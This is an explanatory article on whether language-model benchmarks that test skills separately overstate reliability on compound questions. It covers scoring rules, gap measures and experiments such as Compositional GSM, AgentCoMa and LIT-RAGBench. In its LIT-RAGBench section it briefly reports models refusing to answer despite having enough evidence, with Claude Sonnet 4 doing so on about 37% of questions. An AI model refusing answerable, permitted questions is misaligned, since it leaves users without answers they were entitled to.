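# How reliably language models answer questions that combine tables, arithmetic and several documents

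## What a compound question asks of a model, and the argument against testing skills separately

People use language models to answer questions about company filings, research papers, medical records and other documents. Researchers measure how well the models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many are single-skill benchmarks, in which each question requires mainly one skill, such as reading a table or doing arithmetic. A compound question requires two or more such skills together. Critics argue that scores on single-skill benchmarks make models look more reliable on compound questions than they are.

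Suppose a user asks a model by what percentage revenue grew from 2023 to 2024 in the segment that a company called Birch bought. According to document B, Birch bought the North segment of another company, Alder. The table in document A, Alder's annual report, lists North's revenue as 4,200 for 2023 and 5,040 for 2024, but Alder restates the 2023 figure as 4,000 in a footnote. The correct answer is (5,040 − 4,000) / 4,000, or 26%. A model that misses the footnote computes (5,040 − 4,200) / 4,200 and answers 20%.

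The question requires table interpretation, which means finding the right cell and reading it correctly, with its headers, units and notes. Here, the model must notice that a footnote changes one of the figures. It also has to get from Birch to North, and from North to its revenue. Each step from a known fact to the next fact needed is a hop, and a multi-hop question needs at least two. *MuSiQue* (2021), a paper on building such questions, describes questions in which the answer to one step identifies what the next step is about. This question works the same way, since a reader who does not know that Birch bought North cannot tell which row to read. The question also requires multi-document inference, which means drawing a conclusion that no single document contains, because the facts are in different documents. Finally, it requires numerical computation. The model must subtract, divide,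 and know that growth is measured against the earlier year.

All this assumes that the model has been given both documents. In practice, a program often has to search a large collection for the passages and tables that a question needs, a step called retrieval. If retrieval does not find document B, the model's skill at reading tables will not help.

A tester can also ask about each step separately and supply everything else the model needs. Examples of these component questions are "Which segment did Birch buy?", "What was North's revenue for 2023, as restated?" and "By what percentage does 5,040 exceed 4,000?" Much of the dispute is about how a model's answers to component questions relate to its answer to the compound question.

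### How a benchmark scores the answer

*SQuAD* (2016), which introduced a large reading test, defines two scoring rules that recur in this field, exact match and F1. Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer equals a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *BOS Summary* (2026) gives the formula as F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the model's answer, and recall R is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

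These rules can produce odd scores on a question like the one about Alder. Suppose the reference answer is "26%" and a model writes "revenue grew by 26%". Its exact match score is 0. Only one of its four words is in the reference, so P is 1/4, R is 1 and F1 is 40. Now suppose the reference is "revenue grew by 26%" and a model writes "revenue grew by 20%". Three of the four words match, so the wrong answer gets an F1 of 75. Removing punctuation also removes decimal points, so a program that applied the rule literally would turn "2.6%" into "26" and mark it correct when the reference is "26%".

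People lose marks under these rules too. Human answers in *SQuAD* scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because people included or left out inessential phrases. Human testers in *Quasar* (2017) lost credit for writing "0" where the reference had "zero". Exact match, the stricter rule, is still the usual one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring.

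### What a single-skill benchmark looks like

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is the standard historical example for hops. Yang and colleagues showed paid online workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and collected about 113,000 questions that were meant to require both. In one example, the question is when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. A reader must first identify Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the "bridge entity", and North has the same role in the Alder example. In one version of the test, the model receives the two necessary paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. In the other, it has to find them among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, which adds retrieval. The test has no tables and little arithmetic, although some questions require counting or comparing two numbers.

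Many questions labelled multi-hop can be answered with a single hop. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, examined 100 of the bridge questions and judged that only 27 needed more than one hop. Often the irrelevant paragraphs were easy to rule out. If a question asks for the former name of an animal, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, a reader can skip the first step. A model that read each paragraph separately, and so could not combine them, scored 67 F1, close to the best systems of the time. The Alder question would have the same flaw if North were the only segment in Alder's table, because a model could then reach the answer of 26% without opening document B.

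GSM8K is the usual example for arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a set of 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, a woman bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times two is eight dozen, eight times twelve is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is six. The question contains every number needed, apart from common knowledge such as the size of a dozen, so the solver doesn't have to look anything up or read a table.

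However, a benchmark described as "single-skill" can still test several skills. Cobbe and colleagues say the main difficulty of GSM8K lies in both interpreting the question properly and reasoning through the steps, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes. Table benchmarks also combine skills. *Evolving from Lessons* (2026) points out that a question about one table can require a model to understand the layout, locate entries and calculate in several steps, and that a single accuracy figure hides large differences between those operations.

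Tests of this kind have long been too easy for the best models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, wrote that the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K and that some developers had stopped reporting it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists GSM8K among major benchmarks on which the best scores passed 90% between 2020 and 2025. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks no longer reliably separate the top models. The critics' argument matters in practice because a buyer who sees 95% for arithmetic may expect a similar score on a question about Alder's accounts.

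### The argument in four steps

The critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Real tasks often need several skills at once.
2. Common benchmarks test those skills apart.
3. Success on each part does not guarantee success on the whole.
4. Scores on the parts therefore overstate how reliable a model will be in use.

Premise 1 is a claim about work, so benchmark scores cannot settle it. The relevant evidence would be records of what people ask models to do, or tests made up of whole tasks from real jobs. Such tests are scarce; fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. The benchmark literature does little to show how often analysts and auditors meet questions like the one about Alder, though they plausibly do so all the time.

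Existing tests support premise 2 only in a weaker form: tests with demanding questions that each require several abilities together are rare. In Bean and colleagues' review, 61.2% of the benchmarks that defined their target described it as a composite of several abilities. This does not refute the premise, because a test can define "reasoning" as logic plus arithmetic and then examine the two in separate questions. Some tests that combine tables with text do have questions that require several abilities together, but *SPARTA* (2026) objects that the questions in existing table-and-text benchmarks are shallow and mostly follow simple chains.

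Premise 3 can be read weakly, as saying that a model that sometimes slips at each step will slip more often over several steps, which hardly anyone would dispute. The strong reading is that combining steps itself causes errors, so that a model fails at steps inside the compound question that it performs correctly alone. Telling these readings apart requires asking the same model both the compound question and its component questions, about the same facts. Researchers can make such question sets from existing tests. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020), for example, split HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions, each with its own answer. A low score on a new, difficult benchmark is much weaker evidence for the strong reading, since its tables may be messier or its arithmetic harder than in the single-skill tests.

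Whether separate skill tests overstate a model's reliability on compound questions depends on what people infer from the scores. Someone who takes 95% on GSM8K as the chance of a correct answer about North's growth expects too much, but a careful reader would already expect less, so the claim has to specify which expectation it means. It also depends on sound tests. If whoever wrote the Alder question had missed the footnote, the reference answer would be 20%, and a model that correctly answered 26% would be marked wrong. Evidence on the claim would therefore come from tests whose questions and scoring have been checked, under conditions close to actual use, with unfamiliar tables, text around the tables and figures that the model has to find.

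There is also a reasonable case for testing skills separately. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers do this for the components of a composite ability, because the results are easier to interpret. Suppose a model answers 31% to the Alder question. It may have picked the wrong segment, misread a cell or divided incorrectly, and you can't tell which from the final answer alone, but you could if each step had its own question. The critics' main point still holds, because a test can be good for diagnosis and still predict performance on the whole task poorly.

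### TableQuest and the history of the argument

The argument against testing skills separately dates from at least September 2024. In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) named HotpotQA and GSM8K among tests that cover "isolated aspects" of performance, and introduced FRAMES, a benchmark that combines retrieval, factual accuracy and reasoning.

Three months later, *Benchmarking Table Comprehension in the Wild* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) made the same complaint about table benchmarks. It said that earlier ones had concentrated on "narrow skill sets" such as recognizing tables, calculating from them or summarizing them, while a skilled person uses those skills together. It also objected that the benchmarks usually presented tables without the surrounding text. (The paper cites TAT-QA, a 2021 finance benchmark that mixes tables and text, so this objection applies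 to most earlier benchmarks, not all of them.) The paper introduced TableQuest, a benchmark based on the annual filings of S&P 500 companies. Its 240 questions are divided equally among three levels of difficulty. Easy questions require a figure from a table cell, medium ones require a calculation, and hard ones require a short written analysis of the figures.

OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo generated the questions and reference answers in rounds, with instructions to write first for middle-school pupils, then for high-school pupils, and then as a professor of corporate finance. Finance experts helped with the guidelines, and four science and engineering graduates checked a sample of 50 questions from each level. Pan and colleagues then tested seven models and concluded that the models located facts with reasonable accuracy but often struggled with more complex reasoning or multi-step calculation.

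Their accuracy figures give this only limited support. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 62.5% on the easy questions and 59.6% on the medium ones. Two models, Qwen2-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, scored the same on both, and GPT-4-turbo did slightly better on calculation (67.5%) than on extraction (63.75%). The largest fall was for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 68.75% to 60%, or seven questions out of 80. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

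The hard questions have no accuracy figure. Instead, GPT-4-turbo compared the models' answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4o, and Pan and colleagues turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the relative scores used in chess. Several models have much lower ratings on hard questions than on easy ones. This shows that they lost more comparisons on the hard questions, but not how often their answers were wrong. The choice of judge is also a problem, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions and was one of the models being rated. It came first overall, nearly 270 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Gemini was slightly more accurate on the easy and medium questions.

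TableQuest thus states the argument better than it proves it. Its easy questions are also not the component steps of its medium ones, so even a large gap between the levels would not have shown that combining skills was the cause.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, March 2026) made the same complaint in its review of benchmarks for models that answer from retrieved documents, including FRAMES. It argued that practical use often requires a model to interpret complex tables and reason in several steps at the same time, and that existing work had "not yet captured this compound complexity". Most of the answerable questions in its own benchmark combine two skills.

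## How to tell extra loss from ordinary accumulation of errors

Suppose a model scores 95% on a published test of table reading and 95% on a published test of arithmetic, but only 70% on questions about company filings that require both. One could fairly say that the separate scores overstated the model's reliability by 25 points, but "overstated" can mean three different things here, and each accounts for part of the gap.

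Three things could explain why a model scores 70% on compound questions when a reader expected 95%. First, the reader may not have multiplied the accuracies of the two steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time should get both right about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), which accounts for 5 points. Second, the published tests may have used easier material. Suppose a tester asks the model only to read the right cells in tables from the actual filings, and it succeeds 80% of the time. If arithmetic stays at 95%, the expected accuracy on compound questions falls to 76%, which explains another 14 points. Third, the model may make extra mistakes when it has to do both steps in one answer. Only the last 6 points, from 76% to 70%, could come from this.

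Readers can account for the ordinary accumulation of errors by multiplying the single-skill accuracies together, and test designers can correct for easy material by using realistic tables. But if combining steps causes additional errors, even perfect single-skill tests will give the wrong prediction, and only compound tests can measure the loss. This is the strong reading of the critics' third premise, so the evidence for it has to come from the last 6 points.

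### The product baseline and its limits

The product baseline is the accuracy to expect on a compound question if its steps fail independently. For steps with accuracies p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. Five steps with 95% accuracy each give a baseline of 77%, and ten give 60%. A baseline of 95% on five-step questions requires about 99% accuracy on every step.

*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) uses this baseline for pairs of GSM8K problems in which the answer to one problem becomes a number in the other. Inserting a new number changes the second problem, so the paper measures accuracy on the changed version instead of reusing the ordinary GSM8K score. If the baseline is instead the product of headline scores from two unrelated benchmarks, a shortfall may only show that the benchmarks were easier than the steps in the combined task.

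Independence is a strong assumption. It means that a model is just as likely to get one step right whether or not it gets the other right. Suppose a model answers 100 two-step questions and gets each step right in 90 of them. If the steps fail independently, it gets both right in about 81. If both steps fail on the same 10 questions, perhaps because the filings for those questions are badly scanned, it gets both right in 90. If they fail on different questions, it gets both right in only 80, which could happen if the test's writers paired complicated tables with simple sums and simple tables with harder sums.

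The component scores alone therefore only give a range for the all-parts-correct rate, the share of compound questions whose component questions a model all answers correctly when asked separately. The rate cannot be higher than the lowest component accuracy. It also cannot be lower than 100% minus the sum of the error rates, because each step can spoil at most its own share of the questions:

max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)]) ≤ all-parts-correct rate ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

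If a model gets each of five steps right 95% of the time when tested separately, it could get all five right on anywhere from 75% to 95% of questions. The product of the step accuracies, 77%, is near the bottom of that range. So when a model is accurate at every step, the product can be far below the true all-parts-correct rate but only slightly above it, and using it as the baseline is more likely to make us miss a real loss than find a false one. For example, a model that scored 80% on the five-step questions would appear to beat the baseline by 3 points. But if it could do all five steps separately on 95% of the questions, it would actually be losing 15 points when it had to combine them. For weaker models, the product can be far off in both directions. With two steps at 60%, the product is 36%, but the all-parts-correct rate could be anything from 20% to 60%.

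These bounds do not apply to accuracy on the compound questions themselves, because a model can answer a compound question correctly even when it fails one of the component questions. It may guess, make two errors that cancel, or use a shortcut like those Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA.

For two small models, the product of the step accuracies is close to how often the model gets both steps right. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that combine an everyday choice with one arithmetic operation, and reported both the accuracy on each step and how often both were right. For Microsoft's Phi4 Mini, the product is 67.5%, and the model got both steps right in 66.1% of cases. For GeneralReasoner 4B, the product is 72.2%, and the model got both right in 73.9% of cases. The product is therefore 1.4 percentage points too high for Phi4 Mini and 1.7 points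 too low for GeneralReasoner 4B.

Multiplying the accuracies of the separate steps looks less reliable on Bamboogle, an older set of two-hop factual questions that Alazraki and colleagues used for comparison. The models they tested averaged 69% on each step, which gives a product of about 48%. But the models got both steps right in 53% of cases, and the compound question right in 52%. They therefore seem to gain 4 points from combining the steps when compared with the product, but lose 1 point when compared with how often they got both steps right.

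Part of this difference may come from averaging over models of different strength. If one model gets 90% on each of two steps and another gets 48%, their average accuracy per step is 69%, which gives a product baseline of about 48%. Calculated separately, the two models' baselines are 81% and 23%, which average 52%. Anyone who uses the product baseline should therefore calculate it separately for each model before averaging.

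### Four measures of a gap

Researchers use at least four measures of how much accuracy a model loses on compound questions, and sometimes give different measures the same name. Hosseini and colleagues take a model's accuracy on the compound questions and subtract the product of its accuracies on the component questions. They call the result the "reasoning gap", and it is negative when the model does worse than the product predicts. Readers can often calculate it from published figures, since it requires only average scores. But it has all the problems of assuming that errors on the component questions are independent.

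Alazraki and colleagues replace the product with the observed rate at which a model gets every component of a question right, then subtract compound accuracy from that rate. The difference is the composition gap as defined here. Calculating it doesn't require assuming independence, but the tester has to know how the same model did on each component of each question.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) extends work by Press and colleagues, who named the "compositionality gap". It takes only the cases in which a model solved every hop separately and plots the share in which the model failed the compound question, which can be called the conditional failure rate.

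The same results can give quite different estimates of extra loss. Suppose a model answers 100 compound questions with two steps each. When asked the steps separately, it gets each one right in 90 cases and both right in 84. It answers 63 of the compound questions correctly, including 60 of the 84 for which it got both steps right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compound accuracy minus the product | 63 − 81 | −18 points |
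| Composition gap | 84 − 63 | 21 points |
| Conditional failure rate | (84 − 60) / 84 | 28.6% |

The shortfall from the product is 3 points smaller than the composition gap because the errors overlapped, so the model got both parts right in 84 cases instead of the 81 that the product predicts. The composition gap understates how often the model failed after getting both parts right. This happened 24 times, but the gap subtracts the 3 questions that the model answered correctly despite missing a part. If such correct answers outnumber the failures, the gap is negative. Alazraki and colleagues note that, on the older benchmarks, a minority of models did better on the compound questions than on both steps separately.

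The choice of measure can also change which model looks worse. Suppose a weak model gets all parts right in 20 of 100 cases and fails the compound question in 10 of those, while a strong model gets all parts right in 90 and fails the compound question in 18 of those. If neither model answers a compound question correctly after getting a part wrong, the weak model has the higher conditional failure rate (50% against 20%) but the smaller composition gap (10 points against 18). The conditional rate is the better measure of how well a model combines steps it can do separately. The composition gap is more useful to someone who wants to know how many answers will be wrong because the model failed to combine those steps.

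Papers define the compositionality gap differently. Khandelwal and Pavlick's text defines it as a share of all examples (24% in the case above), but their chart shows the conditional rate (28.6%). Alazraki and colleagues say Press and colleagues define it as the difference in points. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing a reported gap with another figure.

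Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on tasks such as naming the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. OpenAI's GPT-4o failed 49% of the compound questions whose hops it had solved, compared with 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that works through a problem before answering. The rate was 41% for DeepSeek's V3 and 31% for its R1, which also reasons first. The four tasks had only 100 examples each. The prompts asked for short answers and gave no instructions about showing work, so the results are better evidence about models answering at once than about models allowed to reason at length.

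The remaining measure, and the most demanding, is the "composition gap" from *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). They had a stronger model write a roadmap of intermediate goals for each math problem, then tested models on each goal separately and on the full problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with the roadmap plus the correct answer to every goal. A problem counts toward the gap if the model solves every goal separately but fails the full problem at all three levels of help. The table cannot include this measure because it needs extra runs on the 24 failures.

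Wang and colleagues call this a stricter form of the gap that Press and colleagues described. It excludes many failures that the other measures include. For the question about Alder, the roadmap would be to identify the segment, find its 2024 revenue and restated 2023 revenue, and calculate the growth. The answers to the intermediate goals would be North, 5,040 and 4,000, which leaves only the last calculation. A model that usually reads the wrong row when it works unaided would probably answer correctly with this help, so its unaided failure would not count as a composition gap. This measure can therefore be low even if there is a large loss when the model has to carry results from one step to the next by itself.

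The "composition gap" that Wang and colleagues measure can also overstate the extra loss. They do not test the final step, which turns the intermediate answers into the solution, because showing or testing it would give the solution away. A model could therefore fall into the gap only because it cannot do that step. For the Alder question, this would be like testing whether a model can find the three facts but not whether it can calculate a growth rate, and then blaming a wrong answer on trouble combining the facts.

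### Luck, consistency and changes of format

All of these measures use a correct answer to a component question as evidence that the model can do that step. A model that answered correctly by luck may fail the same step in the compound question for reasons unrelated to combining steps.

Suppose a model has the same 90% chance of getting each step right on every question, independently of its other attempts. When asked the two component questions separately, it gets both right in about 81 of 100 cases. It also gets about 81 of the 100 compound questions right, but not all in the same cases. The conditional failure rate, which counts only cases where it got both parts right separately, is therefore about 19%, even though combining the steps did no harm. The composition gap and the shortfall from the product are both correctly zero.

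A tester can estimate this effect by asking the component questions twice and counting how often a model that got every part right the first time misses one the second time. In the worked example above, the model answered 71% of the compound questions correctly when it had got both parts right, but only 19% (3 of 16) when it had not. Luck cannot be the whole explanation, because the two rates would be about the same if every question were equally a matter of chance. But luck could still account for some of the 28.6% of compound questions that the model missed after getting both parts right.

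Yu and colleagues tried to remove such cases. They tested small models on questions about dates and the order of events, which the models had to answer from memory. They asked each component question, also asked for each underlying fact in several wordings, and kept a compound question only if the model answered consistently throughout. This removed 15 to 44% of the questions that had passed the simpler check, which used only the component questions, depending on the model. The simpler check had inflated the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points. Many failures remained, so unstable knowledge explains only part of the problem.

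However, the stricter filter leaves few questions. On questions that required only two facts, three of the models had conditional failure rates of 0% (0 of 17), 12% (3 of 25) and 47% (9 of 19). The filter also keeps a different set of questions for each model, so the rates do not compare the models on the same questions.

Average accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, does not measure how repeatable its answers are. Suppose two models both average 90% on 100 questions. One always gets the same 90 right, and the other has a 90% chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. If a tester asks every question five times, the first model gets 90 of them right all five times, and the second only about 59. A user who repeats a question will often expose the second model's mistakes, while the first model will repeat the same wrong answer.

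A model is robust to changes of format if it gives the same answer when the same table is supplied as a web page instead of a spreadsheet export, or when a user rephrases the question. A model can give the same answer every time an identical prompt is repeated and still lack this robustness. Yu and colleagues ran their models in a mode that always selects the most probable next word, so repeated runs should give much the same output. They varied the wording instead, so their "stability" is mostly robustness to rephrasing. The equivalent check for reading figures from a table would be to present the same table in several layouts.

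Wang and colleagues use a more generous standard, counting a problem or an intermediate goal as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. This can change how models rank. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28.4% of its unaided attempts and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in 25.7%, but gpt-oss-20b solved more of the problems at least once (45.5% against 40.4%).

The generous standard, which counts a step as solved if any attempt succeeds, can also create an apparent gap. A model with a 20% chance of getting a step right has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts, so it would appear able to do both of two such steps in 69% of cases. But to answer the compound question, it must get both right in the same attempt, and the chance of that happening at least once in eight attempts is only 28%. The result is a 41-point gap even though combining the steps causes no extra loss. Wang and colleagues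 largely avoid this problem by giving the model the intermediate answers, so that it doesn't need to get both steps right in the same attempt. Testers who don't provide those answers need a stricter standard for the individual steps.

### LIT-RAGBench

LIT-RAGBench, which Itai and colleagues built to test combined skills, is a good check on the definitions above. It has five categories. Logic means matching differently worded facts, such as recognizing that a 35-year-old meets the condition "20 or older and under 40". Integration means collecting facts from two or three documents. Table covers four table formats, including web tables with merged cells. Reasoning covers multi-hop questions and calculation. Abstention means declining to answer when the evidence is missing, incomplete or contradictory.

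The first four categories contain ten narrower skills, which Itai and colleagues call aspects, and 54 main questions test them. Twelve questions involve one aspect and 42 involve two, always from different categories. One question asks which research theme an invented company, GreenWave, had officially adopted. A press report links GreenWave to a university and a grant program, and a table with merged cells lists the program's research themes by university. The model has to connect GreenWave to the university and then read the right row of the table.

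Three native Japanese speakers wrote the questions with help from GPT-5, and Itai and colleagues kept only those that two reviewers approved. The companies, products and people are fictional, so a model cannot answer from memory. It receives the relevant passages mixed in random order with irrelevant ones, at least eight in total, so the test does not include retrieval. Another 60 questions test abstention, and 54 of these repeat the main questions with the relevant passages removed. GPT-4.1 judges whether each answer agrees with the reference. The test also has an English translation.

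Itai and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from August 2025. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 0.872 in both Japanese and English, but it did not lead on the main questions. Averaged over the four main categories, o4-mini scored 0.900 in Japanese against GPT-5's 0.852, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.870 in English against GPT-5's 0.828. GPT-5's overall lead over them came from abstention, where, for example, it scored 0.900 in Japanese against o4-mini's 0.783. The overall score is therefore not a reliable guide for choosing a model to answer compound questions from documents.

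The category scores cannot show a composition gap either, because each two-aspect question is marked right or wrong in both of its categories. A model that reads the GreenWave table correctly but misses the link to the university loses a point for Table as well as for Reasoning, so the Table score does not measure table reading alone. *J-RAGBench* (板井, 長谷川 and colleagues), the same team's Japanese slides on an earlier version, lists 12 questions under Integration, 23 under Reasoning, 30 under Logic and 31 under Table. These counts total 96 for 54 questions, and two-aspect questions account for 84 of the 96.

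With those counts, GPT-5's Japanese scores correspond to 82 credits out of 96. Since a one-aspect question is worth one credit and a two-aspect question two, several very different results would give the same total:

| One-aspect questions correct | Two-aspect questions correct | Total credits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 (100%) | 35 of 42 (83%) | 82 |
| 10 of 12 (83%) | 36 of 42 (86%) | 82 |
| 8 of 12 (67%) | 37 of 42 (88%) | 82 |

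GPT-5 might do much worse when a question combines two skills, about the same, or much better, and the total would not change.

The individual errors are more informative, though Itai and colleagues do not count them. Smaller models often missed facts that the documents only implied. In one case, the documents gave a company's 2025 rank and its improvement since 2024, but the models could not work out the 2024 rank. Itai and colleagues say that such failures "frequently co-occurred" with tables, which fits the idea that reading a table leaves a model less capacity for inference. But 31 of the 54 questions involve a table, so more than half of all errors might occur on those questions by chance. To show an effect, they would need to compare how often models missed implied facts with and without a table.

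Other errors did not depend on combining skills. A model asked to compare the prices of three meeting rooms ignored a note about a weekend surcharge, much like a model that misses Alder's footnote. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into several passages and shuffled them, nearly all models failed to extract the data, even though each passage repeated the column headings. Models also sometimes refused to answer when they had enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 37% of the English main questions, or about 20 of 54. A refusal does not show which step the model would have failed.

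Reference answers may also contain errors. In one example from the slides, the material costs are 160, 15, 120 and 180 yen. The slide shows one answer as 375 yen and the other as 385, and attributes the difference to a model's faulty addition, but the costs add up to 475. The error may be only in the slide. If it is also in the test, the test would mark a correct answer wrong.

Itai and colleagues name the small sample and the uneven number of questions per aspect as their main limitations. There are 35 possible pairs of aspects from different categories and only 42 two-aspect questions, so most pairs appear just once. The one-aspect group has only 12 questions. If a model got 11 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 65% to 98%. The interval for 35 correct answers on the 42 two-aspect questions is about 69% to 92%, which is inside that range.

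Itai and colleagues released the questions, prompts and code, and their design labels each question with its aspects, so anyone can run a model and compare its accuracy on one-aspect and two-aspect questions. They do not list the models' individual answers as part of the release, so comparing the original 15 models would probably mean running them again. Even then, a difference in accuracy could reflect harder material, because the one-aspect questions are about different documents and are not the component steps of the two-aspect ones. A better use of the release would be to write component questions for the two-aspect questions. For GreenWave, one would ask which university and grant program it worked with, and another would name the university and ask the model to find its marine plastics theme in the table.

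## Experiments that test the same steps alone and together

Four experiments help test the strong reading of premise 3, that combining steps causes errors beyond those made on the separate steps, because they give the same model both compound questions and at least some of the separate steps. Three use problems about mathematics or dates, and the fourth uses short everyday tasks. All the questions are plain text, and none of the experiments is mainly about tables.

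These experiments can show whether models lose accuracy when they combine steps that they can do separately, but not how much they would lose on the question about Alder, because the models never had to match a row to a column heading or notice a footnote. The everyday tasks are the most similar to the Alder question, because a model has to decide which of several listed figures count before it calculates, much as a reader of Alder's accounts has to pick the right row.

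### Chaining two school problems

Hosseini and colleagues built Compositional GSM, the oldest of the four tests, in October 2024 by chaining pairs of GSM8K questions. In the first question of one pair, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The problem is to find the number of female unicorns in the Highlands. The answer, 6, becomes X in the second question, where Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. The problem is to find the size of Timothy's locker. Zack's is 24 cubic inches, so Timothy's is 48.

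Changing a number can make a question absurd, for example by requiring half a person, so Hosseini and colleagues chose numbers that kept the answer a positive whole number. They also had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro solve the changed questions, and checked by hand any question for which fewer than 4 of 16 solutions gave the expected answer. The finished test had 1,200 pairs.

Most models scored below the product baseline, and cheap models fell furthest below it. Hosseini and colleagues compared an expensive and a cheap model in each of four families. The cheap models scored about the same or slightly lower on GSM8K, but on the pairs they fell 2 to 12 times as far below the baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved more than 80% of high-school competition problems but fewer than 60% of the chained GSM8K problems.

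One of their training experiments is relevant to premise 4, that scores on the parts overstate reliability. They trained Google's Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K's practice questions. Accuracy on the pairs rose for the first 100 training steps and then dropped, while accuracy on GSM8K was still rising at 400 steps. A developer who watched only the GSM8K score would have thought the model was still improving.

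Hosseini and colleagues then looked for the cause. Memorized GSM8K answers explain little, because most models scored about the same on the original questions as on versions with a changed number, where a memorized answer would be useless.

Distraction explains more of the drop in accuracy on paired questions. The first question in a pair does not depend on the second, so a model should answer it equally well whether or not the second follows. Several models did worse when the second question followed, often because they overlooked a detail such as "each" or "per month".

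Several models also solved the second question less often than when they saw it alone, even when they had answered the first correctly. Accuracy fell when the second question needed the first one's answer, but it hardly fell when Hosseini and colleagues put an unrelated question in front of the second one, so the extra text was not the main reason.

This control comes close to isolating combination as the cause. However, to solve a pair, a model has to notice that X stands for the first answer and put that number into the second question, and neither question tests this on its own. One could count this as combining itself or as a small third step that nobody tested separately. Either way, it would be trivial for a person, and a buyer who looked only at GSM8K scores would not expect a model to fail at it.

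### Combining a choice with a calculation

AgentCoMa, which Alazraki and colleagues released in August 2025 and later revised, has shorter questions and a cleaner design. Each compound question requires one choice based on everyday knowledge and then one arithmetic operation. In a sample question, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. The model has to say how many items must go into a weatherproof cabinet if all the electrical ones belong there. The answer is 1 + 3 + 1, or 5.

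The first component question leaves out the numbers and asks which items go into the cabinet. The second names the drill, the cords and the blower as the items to store and asks how many there are. Together the two questions cover the whole task, whereas Compositional GSM leaves the substitution step untested.

People with postgraduate training in computing or machine learning wrote the questions by hand, after GPT-4o produced questions that needed only arithmetic. A second expert solved each handwritten question before it entered the benchmark. The main test has 180 questions, split evenly among housework, web shopping, science experiments, personal assistance and travel planning.

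Alazraki and colleagues tested 61 models whose weights anyone can download. Median accuracy was above 85% on each step. The median model got both steps right separately in nearly 75% of cases, but answered only 42% of the compound questions correctly. All 61 models had a composition gap, ranging from 12.8 points, for a weak model that rarely got both steps right separately, to 41.1 points.

| | Choice (%) | Arithmetic (%) | Both right (%) | Compound (%) | Composition gap (points) |
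|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 56.7 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 | −3.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best compound score of the 61 models, at 73.3%. The product of its accuracies on the two steps is 90.2%, almost exactly how often it got both right when they were asked separately. Ordinary accumulation of errors therefore explains the fall from about 95% on a single step to 90% on both, but not the further fall to 73.3%, a difference of 30 questions out of 180.

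The comparison with Qwen3 32B matters more to someone choosing a model. The two models score nearly the same on the separate steps, and Qwen3 32B gets both steps right slightly more often, but it is almost 17 points behind on the compound questions. Someone who saw only the scores for the separate steps could not have predicted this gap and might well have picked the worse model.

The people in the table were 45 paid online workers with at least a high-school education, who worked without calculators or web search. They did worse than Llama 3.3 70B on each step but better on the compound questions, so the compound questions are not simply confusing. The workers' "both right" figure is not quite comparable with the models'. To avoid giving away answers, Alazraki and colleagues never gave one person a compound question and its components, so two different people answered the two steps. If the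 same person had answered both, the errors would probably have overlapped more, making the figure higher. That might turn the apparent gain of 3.9 points into a small loss, but it is very unlikely to produce a loss of 17 or 35 points.

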